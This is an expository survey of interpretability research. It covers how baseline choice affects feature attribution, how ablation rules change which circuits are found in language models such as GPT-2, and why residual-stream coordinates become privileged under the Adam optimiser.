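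The researchers compared the baselines by replacing the most highly credited pixels in 1,000 images and measuring how quickly the classifier's score fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the alternatives. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels by blurring them. In another test, which replaced a box around the centre of the credited region, all the baselines performed similarly, and only slightly better than random scores. The researchers did not choose a best baseline. They also warned against judging the maps by eye, because a map that neatly outlines the object may show what a person would look at rather than what the network used.

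More recent results also show large effects. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a comparison on 500 images, using a test that removes and restores the most highly credited pixels. Integrated gradients, which follows a straight line from the baseline to the image, scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. A method that follows a different route varied by only 0.03. One likely problem with the straight line, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), is that it may start among images unlike any in the training data, where training did not constrain the gradients.

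Removal tests need a baseline of their own, because each removed pixel must be replaced with some value. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that this choice can change which attribution method scores best, even for a linear model. Integrated gradients and occlusion are among the best possible methods if removed pixels are set to zero, but other methods take their place if the pixels are replaced with random noise. A good score on a removal test is therefore weak evidence that a method uses the right baseline.

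Some methods have an implicit baseline. Multiplying each input by its gradient, for example, compares the input with zero. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) trained networks on simulated tables of data in which they knew the true effect of every input. One input had an average value of 2 and a coefficient of 1, so it contributed about 2 to the average prediction when compared with zero, but about nothing when compared with its own average. Most methods' scores still rose and fell with the true effects. Plain gradients were an exception because they measure sensitivity to small changes. Koenen and Wright conclude that the methods disagree mainly because they use different baselines.

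The disagreement is easier to resolve here than it often is, because the simulated data had no interactions between inputs. If F(x) = f1(x1) + f2(x2), then x1 gets the credit f1(x1) − f1(x1′). A new baseline shifts that credit by the same amount in every case, so a reader who knows the function and both baselines can convert one set of scores into the other. For g, whose inputs interact, the shift varies from case to case. Moving the baseline from (0,0) to (1,0) lowers x1's credit by 0.5 in the case (1,1) but leaves it at zero in the case (1,0).

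### What the axioms fix

If experiments cannot settle the choice, perhaps general principles can. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, start with four. One is completeness. The others are:

- Linearity: the credits for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their credits.
- Dummy: an input that never affects the output gets no credit.
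- Non-decreasing positivity: if the output never falls as the inputs move from the baseline towards the case, no credit is negative.

For smooth models, the only methods that satisfy these four principles are those that integrate gradients along a path on which each input moves in only one direction, or that average over several such paths. Integrated gradients uses the straight line. Baseline Shapley averages over all paths that change one input at a time.

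Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) consider the function min(x1, x2), which returns the smaller of two inputs, at the point (1,3) with the baseline (0,0). Integrated gradients gives x1 all the credit because x1 is always the smaller input on the straight line from the baseline to (1,3). Shapley values give each input half the credit because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

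Singling out the straight line requires more principles. The 2017 paper proposed symmetry, which requires equal credit for interchangeable inputs that have equal values in both the case and the baseline. Later researchers found that other routes also satisfy it, because a route can be straight whenever those values are equal and bend otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the argument by also requiring that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, not affect the credits. They also give three other sets of conditions that lead to integrated gradients. One specifies how to share credit for products. For x1¹⁰⁰ × x2 with a baseline of zero, x1 gets 100/101 of the credit, whereas Shapley values would split it equally.

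All of these results take the baseline as given. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define an attribution method as a function of the model, the case and the baseline, and their principles constrain how the method uses them. The condition about units, for example, requires the baseline to be converted along with everything else, so a baseline of 0°F becomes about −18°C. Someone who enters zero on both scales has chosen two different temperatures. Similarly, if each input's average has been subtracted, as is common, a baseline of zero means the average case.

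### What positive credit does not imply

A positive credit does not always mean that increasing the input would increase the output, though people often read it that way. Kumar and colleagues show this with the model 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, and the output at x = 1 is 2, so the model's only input gets a credit of +2. But 2 is the model's highest possible output, so any change in x would lower it.

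Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a much more general result. Suppose someone wants to know how the output depends on input j within a distance δ of its present value, and has to choose between two hypotheses using only the credits. The theorem assumes that:

- The method is complete. It is also linear in the sense that, when a model is a sum of functions of one input each, an input's credit depends only on its own function and baseline.
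- Input j can vary continuously over an interval wider than the range in question, and the baseline gives some probability to values that lie in this interval but outside the range.
- The possible models include every function that follows either hypothesis inside the range and consists of two linear pieces outside it.

Under these assumptions, a test that uses the credit to choose between two hypotheses about a model's behaviour near the case does no better than a coin toss in the worst case. If we take the lowest probability of a correct answer among the models that fit each hypothesis, the two probabilities add up to at most 1, as they do for a coin toss. This is because for any credit and any behaviour near the case, some possible model has both. Its behaviour farther away can make up whatever difference from the baseline the credit requires.

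This is a worst-case result about a large class of models, and a trained network may be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues so also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used the credits to predict whether raising or lowering an input gave a higher output on average, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. For integrated gradients, a baseline of average input values generally did worse than one of minimum values, but both were often near chance. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not on images.

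For such questions, the researchers recommend changing the input and running the model again. In one example, they ask whether a model is sensitive to a watermark covering ten pixels of an image. If the output cannot change faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

### A different baseline as a different question

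Merrick and Taly accept nearly all of this, but reply that people usually explain an event by contrast with something that did not happen. To explain why a student's essay got a B+ rather than an A−, for example, it is more useful to compare it with the A− essays than with every essay in the pile. A baseline specifies what to compare against. Compared with (1,0), where g does not fire, g fires at (1,1) because x2 is on. Compared with (0,1), where g also does not fire, it fires because x1 is on. Both answers are correct, and they do not conflict because they answer different questions.

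By the same reasoning, the impossibility theorem need not count against attribution. Explaining why a loan applicant did worse than someone else need not tell us whether a slightly higher income would help the applicant. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) similarly argues that each way of replacing removed inputs suits a different question.

Stating the comparison explicitly can make an explanation more useful. Merrick and Taly examined a loan applicant whose risk of default a model scored at 0.28. Compared with all applicants, whose average score was 0.14, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received about 0.00 credit. Compared with the applicants whom the model would accept, whose average was 0.05, they received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. A rejected applicant presumably wants the second comparison, since the first would wrongly suggest that these inputs did not matter.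 For the same reason, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains how a classifier labels slides with tumours by comparing them with slides without tumours.

The reply convincingly explains what the scores mean. Under it, the three rows for g no longer conflict, and the scores are relative to a baseline in the same way that many ordinary measurements are relative to a reference point. The reply is less helpful for choosing a baseline, because a question stated in words may be compatible with many different numerical baselines.

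In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) trained a network to distinguish simulated particle collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy quark from ordinary background collisions. Physicists in this field want to know what makes the signal different from the background. A baseline of all zeros does not suit that question, because some of the inputs cannot be zero and an angle of zero means something specific. Averaging over background collisions worked better. When they retrained the network on only the most highly credited inputs, those chosen with background baselines gave higher accuracy for lists of up to about 15 inputs.

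There were ten kinds of background collision, and the question did not determine how to weight them. The researchers tried equal weights and weights proportional to how often each kind occurs. The masses of certain reconstructed particle jets ranked among the top five inputs with equal weights, but much lower with proportional weights. The retraining test showed only a small difference in accuracy, so it gave little reason to prefer either ranking.

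Someone who asks why a network labels an image a goldfinch may have no alternative in mind. Even if they mean "rather than no bird", the baseline could be a black image, a blurred one, or the same garden with the bird edited out. Doctors have a more definite contrast, the same patient without the disease. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) shows that when the baseline is a perfect healthy version of a scan, integrated gradients credits only the diseased areas, because pixels that are the same in both scans get no credit. But nobody has the perfect healthy scan, so another model has to generate an approximation, and the explanation then depends on what that model treats as part of the disease.

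### Averaging over baselines

If no single baseline stands out, it is tempting to average the credits over many. Someone then has to choose the distribution, and Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether this has "simply postponed the problem". For g it has. Let x1 be on in a fraction p1 of the baselines and x2 in a fraction p2, independently. At the case (1,1), both methods then give

Credit for x1 = (1 − p1)(1 + p2)/2

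Credit for x2 = (1 − p2)(1 + p1)/2

If x1 is on half the time and x2 is on 90% of the time, x1 gets a credit of 0.475 and x2 gets 0.075. Swapping the frequencies swaps the credits. Correlations computed with these same frequencies made g look like a detector of x1 or of x2. Averaging over the data makes an explanation meant to concern one case depend on the reference distribution again.

The average is also harder to interpret as a contrast. With these frequencies the average output of g is 0.45, but g outputs only 0 or 1 when its inputs are 0 or 1. Kumar and colleagues make the general point that comparing an output with the average means asking why it was not the average, when there may be no possible case with that output. Using the average case as a single baseline has a related drawback. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) supports explicit baselines because they make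 the question clear, but warns that the average state of a physical system may never occur.

Averages can also hide large effects. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a particular hour. Averaged over the data, the hour of the day was credited with only 3 rentals, yet it had a larger effect than any other input in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. It raised the prediction relative to some baselines and lowered it relative to others, so these effects nearly cancelled in the average.

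Merrick and Taly recommend checking how much the credits vary across baselines before trusting their average, and grouping baselines that give similar credits. They did this for a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. More than half of the baselines were people much like the person being explained, and comparisons with them gave almost no credit to any input. A group of 4% had large capital gains, which accounted for most of the difference between their scores and that person's. The average over all baselines had almost hidden this pattern. When they instead drew each baseline value evenly from its whole range, capital gains got nearly all the credit, because almost every artificial person had some, although more than 90% of the real people had none.

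## Does a circuit change when removed parts are replaced by different values?

Baselines matter inside a network as well as at its inputs. To find out what an internal part does, researchers often remove it, or "ablate" it, and see how the output changes. As with an input, removing a part means giving it some other value. That value can determine whether the part seems to matter, and therefore whether researchers include it in a circuit.

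### Finding and scoring a circuit

Most language models consist mainly of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which are layers of units that process each position separately. To find a circuit for a task, researchers usually pair a clean prompt with a corrupted one that has a different correct answer. They then copy one component's activity from the corrupted run into the clean run and record how much the output changes (Li and Subramani, 2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*). Doing this for every component is slow, so researchers often estimate all the effects together by applying integrated gradients along the line between the two inputs. The components with the largest effects form the circuit.

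The most studied example is the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, an early language model. For example, given the prompt "Ann and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to", the model should continue with "Ann". The model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. The margin is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one.

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, express this as a percentage:

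Faithfulness = 100 × (margin with everything outside the circuit ablated) / (margin of the full model)

The reverse test, often called knockout, ablates the circuit and leaves everything else running. If the circuit matters, performance should fall.

Completeness is a further requirement: the circuit should respond to damage as the full model does. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, choose a set of components S and measure how much the margin falls when S is removed, first in the full model M and then in the circuit C:

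r(C) = average of (margin of C − margin of C without S)

Incompleteness of C = |r(M) − r(C)|

Networks can compensate for damage. Three attention heads in GPT-2 normally contribute much of the signal for the correct name, but removing them lowers its margin only from 2.57 to 2.29 because eight backup heads take over. A circuit that leaves out the backups can appear complete until someone removes the three main heads. Its incompleteness was 0.47, compared with 0.30 for the full documented circuit.

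Both formulas require ablating most of the network, so the replacement value affects nearly everything in them.

### What to put in the gap

Suppose a unit adds its activation directly to the output with a weight of 1. Its activation on this prompt is 2.6 and its average activation is 2.5 (these numbers are invented). Replacing an activation a with a value r lowers the output by

w × (a − r)

where w is the weight. Setting the unit to zero removes 2.6, while setting it to its mean removes 0.1. A second unit has the same weight, an activation of 1 and a mean of 0, so both replacements remove 1. If the circuit has room for only one unit, zero ablation selects the first and mean ablation selects the second.

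Zero ablation tests what would happen if the part contributed nothing, but zero is not necessarily a neutral value. If the first unit always stays between 2.3 and 2.7, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input they never received during training, and that alone may make the output worse.

Mean ablation replaces a part's value with its average over a set of inputs, which the researcher has to choose. This keeps the part's average contribution but removes any information about the particular input. The mean can be a value that the part never takes. For example, suppose the unit g = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) has inputs that are always 0 or 1, and x1 is 1 half the time, so its mean is 0.5. Replacing x1 with 0.5 when both inputs are 1 gives an output of 0.5, although g only outputs 0 or 1 on real inputs.

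Resample ablation replaces a part's activation with its activation on another input, usually drawn at random. This tests whether it matters which input the activation came from. Each replacement is a value the part really takes, but its combination with the activations in the rest of the network may be new. For example, one head may have its activation from French text while every other head is processing English. If the replacements for several heads come from separate inputs, the combination of those values may also be new.

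Gaussian replacement draws the new value from a bell curve, usually with the part's own mean and variance. It tests whether anything beyond those two statistics matters, but it can produce impossible values, such as a negative activation for a unit whose output is never negative. In another version, researchers add Gaussian noise to the representations of the input words and let its effects spread through the model. Miller and colleagues warn that adding such noise, like zero ablation, can take a model far from its usual activity.

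Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced in 2024, replaces a removed part with the constant that best preserves performance. The remaining drop in performance shows how much the task depends on the part varying across inputs. It is hard to object that a badly chosen constant exaggerated this drop, but the best constant may still be a value the part never produces.

Patching replaces a part's value with its value on a chosen second input, to test whether the difference between the two inputs passes through that part. It cannot detect a part that has the same activity on both inputs. The result also depends on the direction of patching. Suppose the clean input to g is (1,1) and the corrupted input is (0,0). Copying x1 from the corrupted input into the clean one turns the output off, so x1 seems essential. Copying x1 from the clean input into the corrupted one leaves the output at 0,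 so x1 seems to do nothing. As with resampling, the patched value comes from a real input, but the resulting combination of values may not occur on any real input.

The table below compares how far four of these rules move a unit's value on average. Here μ is the unit's mean, σ² is its variance, and replacement values are drawn independently of the current input.

| Replacement | Average squared change in activation | If μ = 2.5 and σ² = 0.01 |
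|---|---|---|
| Zero | μ² + σ² | 6.26 |
| Mean | σ² | 0.01 |
| Resampled | 2σ² | 0.02 |
| Gaussian with the same mean and variance | 2σ² | 0.02 |

Only zero ablation removes the mean. Miller and colleagues point out that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the chosen inputs and preserve what is constant. This is often useful, because a researcher studying how a model picks a name may not want a circuit that includes everything the model needs to write English. But the choice of inputs then helps define the task. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores, including those of the GPT-2 circuit, were highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how researchers ablate, and concluded that such scores reflect the researchers' methods as well as the circuit. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure.

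### Twelve neurons that seemed to know capitals

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a real case similar to the invented unit with an activation of 2.6. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as A for Paris and B for Stockholm. Yavuz searched two layers for neurons that affected the margin between the correct letter and the wrong one. He selected 12 for each question, six with the largest measured effects under zero ablation and six others with the largest estimated effects.

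Setting all 12 neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, whereas zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that the neurons' separate effects added up almost perfectly. The subsets had similar relative effects when he rephrased the questions. One neuron had the largest effect for all ten questions, even after he swapped the options. On their own, these results suggest that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

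He then replaced their activations with values from other capital questions. The margin changed by 1% or less, whether or not the other question had the same correct letter. Using the neurons' mean over other capital questions made almost no difference either. Neither replacement changed the activations much, because they were nearly constant across these questions. A neuron's activation typically differed from its mean on the other questions by 0.12, while its typical size was 2.53. Zero ablation had removed a steady signal that the answer depended on, but there was no evidence that this signal carried information about Paris.

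Yavuz repeated the whole selection on ten new questions. The same neuron ranked first every time, and the effects again added up. The group selected on the original questions lowered the margin on the new ones by 24%, while random neurons again had almost no effect.

The study is small, with one model of 0.6 billion parameters, 20 questions, and one random group per question. Yavuz also changed activations only at the last position of each prompt. The replication makes it unlikely that the results on the original ten questions were a fluke, but it does not show how common such neurons are in larger models. In his second study, on two-step questions, values from other questions did disrupt the answers, so the resampling test does not always come out negative.

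The negative result also depends on the reference inputs, which were all capital questions in the same format. If the neurons represent something common to these questions, such as the need to answer with a letter, resampling would leave that intact. Testing this would require replacement values from prompts in another format. The result is good reason to doubt that the neurons distinguish one capital from another, but it doesn't show what they do represent.

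### Where the result holds up, and where it partly does

Gong and colleagues looked for the backup heads in GPT-2 by removing the three main heads and finding which other heads then became more important. They compared this method with removing each head from the intact model, using four replacement rules. Each score below is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5.

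| Method | Zero | Mean | Resampled | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each head from the intact model | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| Measure how much each head's effect grows | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

The second method does well under every rule, probably in part because it measures how much a head's effect grows when the main heads are removed. A head that contributes the same amount before and after the removal scores zero, however large that amount is. A neuron like those in Yavuz's first study would probably score low for this reason. Gong and colleagues also used the same random replacements in both measurements, so that chance differences between draws could not be mistaken for growth.

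The overall ranking is stable, but two rankings with similar scores can still put different heads at the top. With zero ablation, only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were documented backups. A circuit made of the top eight heads might therefore be somewhat different under another ablation rule.

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tested the same circuit in two ways. They gave the language model Pythia-410M rows of 200 letters, each B or C, and measured how the number of Bs shifted its preference between two arbitrary words. For each of four ways of ordering the letters, they selected up to 12 attention heads. One score measured how much of the shift disappeared when they ablated these heads. The other measured how well they could reproduce the shift by patching in the heads' activations from a row with a different number of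 Bs. A perfect score on either is 1.

They then tested the same heads under eight combinations of ablation and patching rules. The ablations used zeros, means or resampled values, and the patches used means, matched examples, resampled values or Gaussian draws. Across these combinations, the lowest removal scores for the four orderings ranged from 0.52 to 0.81, and the lowest recovery scores from 0.57 to 0.84. Random heads from the same layers scored less than 0.1 in the paper's main experiment, so the selected heads mattered under every combination. But the targets used to select the heads were a removal score of at least 0.85 and a recovery score of at least 0.70. No ordering met the removal target under all eight combinations, and only two met the recovery target.

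Whether a circuit passes or fails can thus change even when its importance does not. Li and colleagues also chose the heads using zero ablation and mean patching and did not repeat the search, so we cannot tell from the audit whether another rule would have selected the same heads.

In another case, changing the replacement rule reversed the result of a comparison between two sets of heads. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) searched a three-billion-parameter language model for heads that classify the sentiment of Indonesian text. They compared this circuit with an equal number of heads that their method had scored near zero. The figures below are percentages of the full model's accuracy, averaged over Indonesian and four related languages.

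| Test | Circuit | Heads scored near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy kept when all other heads are set to their means | 91 | 62 |
| Accuracy kept when all other heads are set to zero | 64 | 70 |
| Accuracy lost when these heads are set to their means | 30 | 6 |
| Accuracy lost when these heads are set to zero | 16 | 6 |

Under zero ablation, the supposedly irrelevant heads are more faithful than the circuit. The circuit still does better in the knockout test under both rules, and Nur'aini and colleagues consider that test more informative here. Their reasoning is plausible, since keeping a few heads while zeroing hundreds of others is a drastic change that may remove interference as well as useful computation. The circuit also had an advantage under mean ablation, because the search used each head's mean as its baseline and the researchers had pruned the circuit partly to keep it faithful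 under it.

### Why OpenAI researchers settled for the mean

A replacement rule can be too strict to yield a usable circuit. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed the task to a set standard. They froze each part outside the circuit at its mean value over the training data. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

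Gao and colleagues took inspiration from a more demanding method, causal scrubbing. Under causal scrubbing, a part counts as irrelevant to a task only if its value can be replaced with any value it takes on the training data without hurting performance. In early experiments, they found this requirement much harder to meet than that of mean ablation. One possible reason, based on the earlier table, is that replacing a unit's value with a resampled one changes it twice as much, in squared terms, as replacing it with the mean, and almost every unit is outside the circuit and so gets replaced.

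They argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make their circuits look better than they are, because unnatural values should harm performance much more often than help it. The search would therefore tend to keep too many parts rather than too few. They also deleted the circuits and confirmed that performance collapsed. The argument is reasonable as a claim about averages, but there are exceptions. Nur'aini and colleagues found a circuit in a smaller model that, for one language, kept 103% of the full model's accuracy under mean ablation, so freezing the other heads had helped slightly.

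Circuits passed the test more easily when removed parts took their values from a paired prompt than when they were set to their mean, but Gao and colleagues found the resulting circuits unsatisfying. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string of text. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them leaves the parts that carry the name undisturbed. The circuit can therefore omit those parts and still score well, even though the task requires them. The mean over the training data does not preserve the name, so under mean ablation the circuit has to include them.

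Mean ablation was therefore a compromise. It exposed more of the computation than patching did, and allowed much smaller circuits than causal scrubbing would have. These advantages concern which circuits are useful to researchers, and don't show that the mean functions as the absence of a signal in the network.

### Is agreement evidence of a real part?

If several replacement rules pick out the same heads, that is some evidence that the heads form a real part of the network. The rules disturb the network in different ways, so their agreement makes it less likely that the result comes from one peculiar replacement value. In particular, if a part matters under resampling as well as zero ablation, it does more than supply a constant.

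But the four rules are not fully independent. For a unit that feeds the output directly, mean, resampled and Gaussian replacement all have the same average effect, w × (a − μ), because their replacement values all have the mean μ. The effect of zero ablation differs from this by w × μ. Gong and colleagues also estimated the replacement values for the three nonzero rules from the same 96 prompts. Their comparison is therefore closer to a test of two baselines than of four, though the random draws also test whether extra noise matters. Their list of correct answers also depended on ablation, since earlier researchers had identified the backup heads by removing the main ones.

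A part can also matter under several replacement rules without being specific to the task. Li and Subramani found circuits for six tasks in five language models. For circuits made of heads and whole MLP blocks, with one search method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits for other tasks did. With another method, the gap was 5.4 points. These experiments used zero ablation, and repeating them with mean ablation led to the same conclusions. This agreement supports the claim that the components are important, but it does not show that they are specific to a task such as addition or identifying names.

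The rules also share a basis, because each replaces the same heads, units or directions. In the earlier example, s1 is +1 for French and −1 for English, s2 is +1 for formal and −1 for casual, and the rotated coordinates are u = (s1 + s2)/√2 and v = (s1 − s2)/√2. If a model's output is s1, it equals (u + v)/√2 in the rotated coordinates. On formal French text, u is √2 and v is 0, so replacing u with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. On casual French text, u is 0, so the same replacement changes nothing.

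Zero and mean ablation give the same results here because both coordinates have a mean of 0, and the same is true for s1 and every other direction in this space. A researcher who started with u and v would conclude with either method that u handles formal French and casual English while v handles casual French and formal English, even though the output depends only on the language.

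## Does a network have a basis of its own?

A researcher cannot determine from covariances alone whether to describe activity by s1 and s2 (language and formality) or by the rotated pair u and v, but the network's structure may provide a reason to choose one pair. Researchers call a basis privileged if the network's structure or training distinguishes it from its rotations. Only some parts of a network have a privileged basis.

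### Rotating a hidden layer

A network without nonlinearities has no privileged basis in its hidden layers. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, give the example of a two-layer network with weight matrices W1 and W2. For an input x, the hidden activation vector is W1x and the output is W2W1x. If Q is any rotation (reflections count too), its transpose Qᵀ undoes it, so

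(W2Qᵀ)(QW1) = W2W1

The network on the left has rotated hidden units but gives the same output as the other network for every input, so no test of the outputs could give us a reason to prefer either. A unit that holds s1 in one network may correspond to a unit that holds u in the other.

Most networks also apply a nonlinearity to each unit separately. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, as the unit g does. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Now rotate the vector first, using the matrix that turns s1 and s2 into u and v:

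Q = (1/√2) × [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

Rotating the vector (1, −1) gives (0, √2). ReLU leaves this unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) again. In the original coordinates, ReLU replaces the −1 with 0 and gives (1, 0).

Changing the later layers could not repair this in general. Without the rotation, ReLU turns (−1, 0) into (0, 0) and (−1, 0.5) into (0, 0.5). After the rotation, both vectors have only negative coordinates, so ReLU turns both into (0, 0) and no later layer can recover the difference.

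Two kinds of change still leave the network's output the same. We can reorder the units along with their weights, or rescale a unit by a positive number, for example by doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights. Neither changes which inputs activate a unit, so the units of a ReLU layer form a privileged basis.

### The residual stream

Transformers, the design behind most language models, contain a place where rotation still works. Attention heads and MLP blocks all read from a shared vector, the residual stream, and add their results back to it. They read through one weight matrix and write through another, and the nonlinearities act only inside the blocks. An MLP block, for example, computes

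F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x)

where x is the residual stream and σ is the nonlinearity. Suppose someone rotates the stream to Qx, replaces W_in with W_inQᵀ, and replaces W_out with QW_out. The block then computes

QW_out σ(W_inQᵀQx) = QW_out σ(W_in x) = QF(x)

*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the input matrix cancels the rotation before the nonlinearity and the output matrix restores it afterwards. Adding QF(x) to Qx gives Q(x + F(x)), the rotated form of the original sum. The same method works for every other block, and the final matrix, which turns the stream into scores for the next word, can undo the rotation.

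Normalisation between the blocks complicates this slightly. The usual method in recent models, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which a rotation does not change. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Unequal gains would break the symmetry, but *QuaRot* (2024) notes that they can first be absorbed into the neighbouring weight matrices. An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). *SliceGPT* (2024) states the symmetry as a theorem for RMSNorm models and shows how to convert LayerNorm models into RMSNorm models.

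For a model with 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream, the rotation has 818,560 free angles, and every setting of them gives a model with the same outputs. So, as far as behaviour goes, a claim about the stream's seventh coordinate depends on an arbitrary choice of rotation. This may help explain why Bolukbasi and colleagues found coherent top sentences about as often for random directions in BERT as for the units they studied, which were coordinates of the residual stream.

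### Why activity lines up with the coordinates anyway

In large language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. If the coordinates were arbitrary in every respect, a strong signal should be spread over all of them. With 1,280 coordinates, a random direction typically has a component along each of only about 3% of its length. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates what causes the unusually large values.

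They measured the effect with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. Methods for finding independent sources use similar fourth moments, but they average over many inputs, while here the average is over the coordinates of one activation vector. If every feature points in a random direction, the coordinates should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. A much higher value shows that activity is concentrated in a few coordinates. A value of 3 is weaker evidence against a privileged basis, since features whose own activity follows a bell curve could produce it even in a privileged basis.

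In a model with 200 million parameters, kurtosis was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues looked at the same activations in randomly rotated coordinates, it fell to almost exactly 3. They then tested possible causes:

- Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike left the large values in place.
- Rotating the weights of the finished model hardly changed its performance, so the model was not relying on the coordinates to avoid rounding errors.
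- Training a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and all the blocks gave the same performance. Kurtosis in the stream was now about 3, but it was high again in the coordinates that the blocks used.

In the last experiment, the large values followed the coordinates in which the computer stored the weights. This suggested that the cause was Adam, the usual method for adjusting a language model's weights during training. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam also divides each weight's change by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients.

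Unlike gradient descent, Adam can take a different step when the coordinates for the weights are rotated. Suppose the gradients for two weights are 3 and 1. Gradient descent changes these weights in the ratio 3 to 1, whether or not the coordinates are rotated. On its first step, Adam changes both by the same amount, say 1. In the coordinates rotated by Q, the gradients are about 2.83 and 1.41, and Adam again changes both coordinates by 1. Rotating this step back gives about (1.41, 0), so only the first of the original weights changes.

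Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally, because their evidence came mostly from ruling out other causes. Caples and Neuhaus tested it directly in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* (2024), using a model with 12 million parameters. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with gradient descent. They trained the gradient descent model for about 16 times as many steps, until it performed as well as the Adam model, so poor training is unlikely to explain the difference.

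Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found a similar contrast in *From Attention to Activation*, with a kurtosis of 140 for Adam and about 3 for gradient descent. They also built a version of Adam that rotates the gradients before computing its averages. This version removed the large values without making the model worse.

Adam may not be the only cause of the large values. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters. Switching most of the training from Adam to Muon, a newer method that does not rescale each weight separately, was not enough to remove the large values. They also had to replace the separate normalisation gains with a single one, and add a matrix to spread out the large values that arose in the word representations, which they still trained with Adam. With all three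 changes, excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for an ordinary model. The two models' average benchmark scores were 41.4 and 41.5, so concentrating activity in a few coordinates did not seem to help the ordinary model.

The training method can also affect what a model learns. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves that gradient descent and Muon preserve a type of rotation symmetry that Adam breaks. Attention heads have this symmetry. A head compares positions in the text using two matrices, W_Q and W_K, but only the product W_QᵀW_K affects the result, so rotating both matrices in the same way doesn't change the model. Singh trained two copies of a transformer that differed only by such rotations. The copies remained equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they separated at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as two copies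 that differed by a tiny amount of random noise. By the end of training with Adam, their W_QᵀW_K products differed by 56%.

Adam's dependence on coordinates may be useful. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) reports that Adam trains transformers worse after a random rotation of the parameter space, though some more structured rotations did no harm or helped. The rotations in Elhage and colleagues' experiments were also structured, because they did not mix parameters from different layers. This may be why those models trained normally.

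The coordinates of the residual stream are therefore privileged in a weaker sense than the units of a ReLU layer. Training can leave a visible trace in them, but a rotation after training can remove that trace without changing the model's behavior. Rotating the activations of a ReLU layer generally does change the model's behavior.

### How the basis changes the credit

The choice of basis also affects attribution. Take the unit g = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) again, and describe its inputs by a = x1 and b = x1 + x2. Both descriptions contain the same information, and in the new one

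g = max(0, b − 1)

In the case (1,1), a = 1 and b = 2, and at the baseline (0,0) both are 0. On the straight line between them, g never depends on a, so integrated gradients gives no credit to a. The gradient for b is 0 on the first half of the line and 1 on the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in b, which is 2, gives b a credit of 1. Shapley values give the same answer. Pairing x1 with x1 + x2 instead of x2 therefore reduces its credit from half to none.

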